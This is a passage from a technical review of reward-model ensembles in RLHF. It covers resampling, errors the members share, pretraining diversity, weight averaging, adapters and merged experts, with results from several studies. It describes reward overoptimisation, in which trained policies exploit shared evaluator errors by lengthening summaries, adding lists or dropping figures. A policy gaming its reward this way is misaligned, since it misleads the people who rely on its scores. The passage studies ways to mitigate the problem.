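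Resampling should matter for the cautious rules because it varies which wrong labels each member trains on. In the noisy version of the 2023 dataset, about 11,500 of the 46,000 labels were wrong, and all five members trained on all of them. If each member had its own bootstrap resample, it would miss about 4,200 of the wrong labels, and a given wrong label would have only a 10% chance (0.632 to the fifth power) of reaching all five members. When a response gets a high score because of a few wrong labels, some members will usually have trained on fewer of them. The members should then disagree about that response, and the minimum or the variance penalty could lower its score.

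The mean would benefit less from resampling than more cautious rules would, because each bad label would have about the same influence on average as it would without resampling. No rule would gain much if an error came from hundreds of similar bad labels, because every resample would contain most of them.

Each member would also lose about 12,700 correct labels and train on only some 29,100 distinct triples. To separate this loss from the gain in variety, an experiment would need three kinds of ensemble:

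- five members that all train on the full dataset with different seeds
- five members that all train on the same bootstrap resample with different seeds
- five members that each train on their own bootstrap resample

The difference between the first and second ensembles would measure the harm from the missing data, and the difference between the second and third would measure the benefit of variety. Researchers would have to try all three rules with each ensemble and tune u separately for each, because resampling increases the members' variance and the same u would then impose a larger penalty. They should compare the resulting policies at the same KL divergence.

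Comparisons of the mean with more cautious rules would need several ensembles of each kind, because repeating PPO with the same five reward models would not show how much the result depends on those particular models. In the 2023 best-of-n results with 44-million-parameter models, the three rules were within half a point of one another, and a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

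Gleave and Irving's results give some reason to expect a small effect, since resampling hardly changed how well disagreement predicted error in their ensembles. But they measured this on a fixed set of summaries. The experiment described here could measure it on responses from a policy trained against the ensemble, where the members disagree most and where any improvement in predicting error would help the cautious rules most.

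## Errors that all the models share

Averaging helps when the members make different mistakes. But they all share mistakes that come from biases throughout the dataset, behaviour the dataset leaves out, or the pretrained network they all start from. If five members each overrate a response by 2 points, their mean and minimum also overrate it by 2 points, and a variance penalty is zero because their scores agree.

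### What resampling cannot vary

Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of equally good chat responses and choose the longer one 6,000 times. In a bootstrap resample of these comparisons, the longer response wins about 60% of the time, give or take half a percentage point. Every model therefore learns to reward length to nearly the same degree.

How much a pattern's count varies across resamples depends on how many triples contain it. If k triples in a large dataset contain the pattern, a resample has k such triples on average, counting duplicates, with a standard deviation of about √k.

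| Triples with the pattern | Chance that a resample misses them all | Typical variation in the pattern's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 45% |
| 100 | practically zero | 10% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 3% |

An annotation habit that appears in a thousand triples affects every model almost equally, so averaging does little to reduce it. Averaging can dilute one annotator's mistake because the mistake affects only some of the models.

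Resampling also cannot fill a gap in the data. If no comparison includes a numbered list, no resample does either, so each reward model has to extrapolate when the policy starts writing lists. How a reward model extrapolates depends largely on the network it started from, so those that started from the same pretrained language model may well extrapolate in the same way. Gleave and Irving suspected this of their ensemble.

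### Why agreement gives false comfort

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error on a response into a part that all members share and a part of its own. As in the earlier variance formula, averaging M members divides only the variance of their own parts by M. If the parts are independent, the expected disagreement is

own variance × (M − 1) / M

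The shared variance does not appear in this formula. Here are two made-up ensembles of five:

| | Shared variance | Own variance | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble X | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The members of X agree ten times as closely as those of Y, but the mean of X has more than three times the error variance. Someone who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore choose the less accurate one.

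Analysing the members' scores cannot reveal an error that all the members share. If five members all give a response 3 points, it may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and all five overrate it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case, that moving any amount from a response's true quality to the shared error leaves every score unchanged. Detecting shared errors therefore takes outside evidence, such as new human judgements or an automatic check of the answer.

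When a stronger model is the standard, any mistake in its score is subtracted from every member's score, so its noise looks exactly like an error the members share. If two standards have independent errors, this noise cancels in the covariance between the errors measured against each of them. But independent standards are hard to find. When the researchers compared two judges from different model families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

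### Five pretraining runs with five seeds each

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much sharing a pretrained network contributes to shared error. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times with different seeds, which produced the 25 reward models per task and size mentioned earlier.

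They used three tasks. Two relied on human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of chat assistant replies. For the third, they trained reward models to judge whether a news summary was consistent with its article, using labels for single examples. They did not resample any of this data.

The models' similar accuracy on held-out data hid differences that appeared once the researchers selected responses for high scores. They had one 3-billion-parameter reward model choose the best of 64 summaries for each post, then scored its choices with the other models:

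| Scored by | Average score | Gain over an unselected summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose the summary | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when it was measured with models from other pretraining runs. Models from the same run revealed less than half of that overestimate. The true overestimate may be larger, because the models from other runs were trained on the same comparisons and would not reveal errors that came from them. Larger reward models did not eliminate the overestimate, which was about 20% of the apparent gain for the smallest models and 26% for the middle size.

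As reinforcement learning went on, pairs of reward models ranked the policy's summaries less similarly, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

#### Win rates of the ensembles

The researchers then compared seed ensembles, whose five members shared one pretraining run, with ensembles whose members each came from a different pretraining run. They used a single reward model or the mean of five to choose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger T5 reward model to judge the chosen summaries against summaries from the unoptimised policy. The table gives the win rates of the chosen summaries.

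| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every size, using different pretraining runs more than doubled the gain from averaging. The chat assistant benefited less. With the largest reward models and the best of 32 replies, its win rate was 77.9% with a single reward model, 80.5% with an average of models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 81.6% with an average of models from different pretraining runs, so different fine-tuning seeds alone brought most of the improvement.

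How the scores were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. With the largest models, each from a different pretraining run, the mean reached 90.0% on summaries, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. With the smallest models, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did slightly better than using the mean alone, at 73.1% against 72.1%.

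The judge had trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the largest models with PaLM 2, another Google language model, which had not trained on these comparisons. It also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models on both tasks. The advantage of using different pretraining runs was statistically significant for summaries but not for the assistant task.

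#### Overoptimisation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. The next table shows how the larger T5 model's score for the policy's summaries changed when the researchers lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01. A fall in the score means the additional optimisation did harm.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | Mean of five pretraining runs |
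|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, every policy got worse. At the middle size, only the ensemble with different pretraining runs still benefited from the weaker penalty. With the largest models, no policy got worse, and the two kinds of ensemble did equally well. But there was more overoptimisation when the judge was PaLM 2 instead of T5, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble can evidently make the results look better than they are.

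#### What every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the trained policies wrote. They found several habits that scored well with the whole ensemble, even though its members came from different pretraining runs:

- The share of the assistant's replies that contained a list rose from about 8% in the comparison data to about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post.
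- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Resampling the comparisons is especially unlikely to remove the members' preference for lists. Preferred and rejected replies contained lists about equally often, so the members did not learn this preference from a simple difference in frequency. It may have come from pretraining, or from some other quality that list-like replies tend to have.

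Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but optimisation magnified the difference, and the trained policies wrote summaries far longer than either. In the news task, all the reward models gave higher scores to short summaries with few figures, which contain few claims that could be wrong. This shared tendency is probably why ensembles improved little on single models there.

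The researchers suggest that members tend to rank close cases differently but extrapolate in the same direction far from the data. Suppose three members award 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for every additional 100 words. When two summaries are similar in length, their ranking depends on other qualities, and the members may well rank them differently. For a response with 1,000 additional words, the members award bonuses of 8, 10 and 12 points, so all three still reward the extra length. A variance penalty with u = 0.5 would lower the mean bonus only from 10 to about 8.7.

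#### Why the conclusion differs from Coste et al.

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious rules with a small KL penalty could prevent overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, because ensembles did better than single reward models in both experiments.

The source of the labels is an important difference between the two experiments. In the Coste experiment, one large reward model both supplied the labels and measured the result. If that model gave longer answers higher scores, length counted as quality, and no test based on its scores could reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for the summarization and assistant tasks, tried a second judge, and examined the text itself, where a doubling in length is visible however the judge scores it.

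They also trained a separate policy to near convergence for each weight of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence during training. A policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence from the initial policy, so the two sets of curves are not directly comparable.

### More varied members

One way to reduce shared errors is to choose models that have less in common. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) illustrates the possible gain with equally accurate models whose errors have the same correlation between every pair. If each model is right 84% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, accuracy approaches 92% as more models are combined. With a correlation of 0.1, it approaches 99.9%, and five models are enough to reach 97%.

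Adding more training runs of the same kind does not lower the correlation between the models' errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate of convergence for the average of reward models drawn from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. Adding models brings the average closer to the mean of that distribution, which still contains any error that every run makes.

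Models from different developers can share a weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when judging a solution. One evaluator was the model itself, from the Qwen family, and the others were Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy rose at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

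This is a demanding test, because the evaluators were general language models not trained on preferences, and one of them was also the policy being trained. Still, it shows that models with different origins can still have errors similar enough for a policy to exploit.

Afrin and Shihab found similarly modest variety in an ensemble of four existing judges. Combining the four reduced error variance only as much as combining about 1.5 independent judges would. That number may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose noise counts as error shared by all four.

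A separate test used mathematics problems, whose answers could be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems and produced at least one correct answer for 44 of them. The mean of five judges selected a correct answer for 12 problems, and the best single judge, chosen on other data, did so for 9. Taking the minimum or subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 13. Averaging improved the choice less clearly than it reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answer. With so few correct answers available, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

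### What several reward models cost

Using three small networks added little compute to a run in 2017, but an ensemble of reward models with billions of parameters adds much more, because each full copy needs its own training, memory and pass over every response. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) measured the difference with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. One model trained in about an hour and scored a batch of 32 responses in 382 milliseconds, while an ensemble of four took about four hours to train and 1,544 milliseconds per batch. Running the copies in parallel would save time but require more hardware.

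The same compute budget could train one larger reward model instead. Eisenstein and colleagues compared a single 3-billion-parameter model with ensembles of five 770-million-parameter models, which have 3.9 billion parameters in total. On the summarization task, the larger model's win rate was 85.3%, compared with 81.4% for an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 85.0% for an ensemble of five pretraining runs. On the assistant task, the figures were 77.9%, 77.6% and 79.2%. The fine-tuning ensemble was therefore no better than the larger model, and the pretraining ensemble required five rounds of pretraining, the stage that uses by far the most compute for a large model.

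Several later methods lower the cost by having the members share parameters. Most of them also give the members more errors in common.

#### Several heads on one network

The members of an ensemble can share one network and each have only their own final linear layer, or head. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a similar design, with small networks on one frozen language model, but here training adjusts the shared network too. Three full reward models of 7 billion parameters each have 21 billion in total, while three heads on a shared network of that size bring the total to little more than 7 billion, since each head has only a few thousand.

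In an ensemble whose heads share a network, each head could learn from its own resample, but the shared network would learn from every triple that reached at least one head. With three heads, that is 95% of the data. If the shared network represents thoroughness and wordiness by the same feature, no head can separate them.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three reward heads on a shared network with three full reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each. They trained policies against the minimum of the three scores and measured true reward with a model of 6.7 billion parameters. Both ensembles reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model and achieved similar true reward. The shared network also trained faster, needing one pass through the comparisons instead of three.

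This may mean that different heads provide enough variety. But the full copies also started from one fine-tuned language model, so they may not have varied much more than the heads did. The experiment did not include an ensemble of models with different pretraining, and it did not test averaging the models' rewards.

#### Small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ a little more. It keeps a network's large weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each chosen one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, the two thin matrices together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. Each member has its own adapter (the thin matrices) and head, so members can differ in how they compute features as well as in how they weigh them.

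Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, tested an ensemble of three members that shared a 7-billion-parameter network but had separate adapters. Training only the adapters worked poorly because the network had never learned to predict rewards. The researchers therefore first trained the whole network with several heads on one set of comparisons, then trained a separate adapter and head for each member on another set. All members share any errors the network learns in the first stage.

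With the mean as the reward, all the ensembles did better than a single reward model on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's responses to those of a baseline. In best-of-n, the adapters did about as well as full copies, and both did better than separate heads. In PPO, the researchers could not run the full ensemble because it required loading several large models at once, and the adapters did best among the methods they could run.

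On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, policies trained with adapters scored 4.35 and those trained with separate heads scored 4.20. The reported uncertainty on each score was 0.10 to 0.12, so the difference could easily be chance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean gave results similar to using the mean alone.

#### Averaging weights instead of outputs

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several complete reward models and then averages their corresponding parameters to form one model. Training takes as much compute as for an ordinary ensemble, but scoring takes no more than for a single model.

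The parameters of several networks can be averaged when the networks descend from one pretrained model and fine-tuning has not moved them too far apart. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, because the same parameter can play a different role in each. The method therefore can't combine reward models from different pretraining runs, which helped most in the experiments with T5. Ramé and colleagues instead varied the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate and the checkpoint from which each reward model started. Averaging checkpoints from a single run required less training but worked less well, because the checkpoints were too similar or came from too early in the run.

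When ensemble members have similar weights, averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs. One explanation for the remaining difference comes from a simplified two-layer model. If a training run learns to use a feature with probability p, averaging outputs gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging weights gives it a weight proportional to p², because averaging scales the feature by p in each of the two layers.

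| Share of runs that learn the feature | Weight with averaged outputs | Weight with averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method suppresses features that only some runs learn, such as those that help a network memorise wrong labels. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an output ensemble did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. They argue that features common to all runs tend to generalise. But all the runs can also learn to favour length, and the table shows that averaging would leave that preference at full weight.

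Weight averaging did better than single reward models in best-of-n and reinforcement learning on summaries, and averaging more models delayed the collapse in true reward. A policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had supplied the preference labels, so its biases counted as quality. Weight averaging also did better than output averaging, but the researchers tested output ensembles with only two members to limit computation, so the result does not show how weight averaging would compare with the usual three to five.

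#### Merging experts

Fu and Xue, whose method dates from December 2025, build the variety into one network and then remove the additional cost. They start from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward block of the network exists in several versions, called experts, and a small router decides which of them process each token. Their method works in these steps:

1. Copy each block into eight experts. One is always active, and the router chooses among the other seven.
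2. Train this network on the comparisons, with the always-active expert contributing 75% of each block's output.
3. Average the experts' parameters into a single block, keeping the 75% weight and fitting the other weights on 1,000 of the comparisons.

| Method | Training time | Time per batch | Relative scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | about 1 hour | 382 ms | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms | 4.04 |
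| Experts without merging | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms | 2.39 |
| Merged experts | about 2 hours | 382 ms | 1.00 |

The researchers compared the policies' responses using a small GPT-4.1 model as the judge. When the router used six experts at a time, the resulting policy won 22.0% of comparisons with a policy trained on the mean of four seeds, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. With four experts, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model therefore performed about as well as the mean in a quarter of the scoring time.

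The reward models were weak, which limits what one can conclude. On comparisons of helpful replies, the single model was right only 44.6% of the time, worse than chance. The mean of four reached 55.0% and the merged model 57.6%. Even the smallest T5 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, which had a fifth as many parameters, averaged 66.7% on comparisons from the same dataset.

All the experts also start as copies of one pretrained block and learn from the same comparisons, so merging cannot average away errors that come from either. In reinforcement learning, true reward under the merged models stayed well above the single model's but still declined after peaking.
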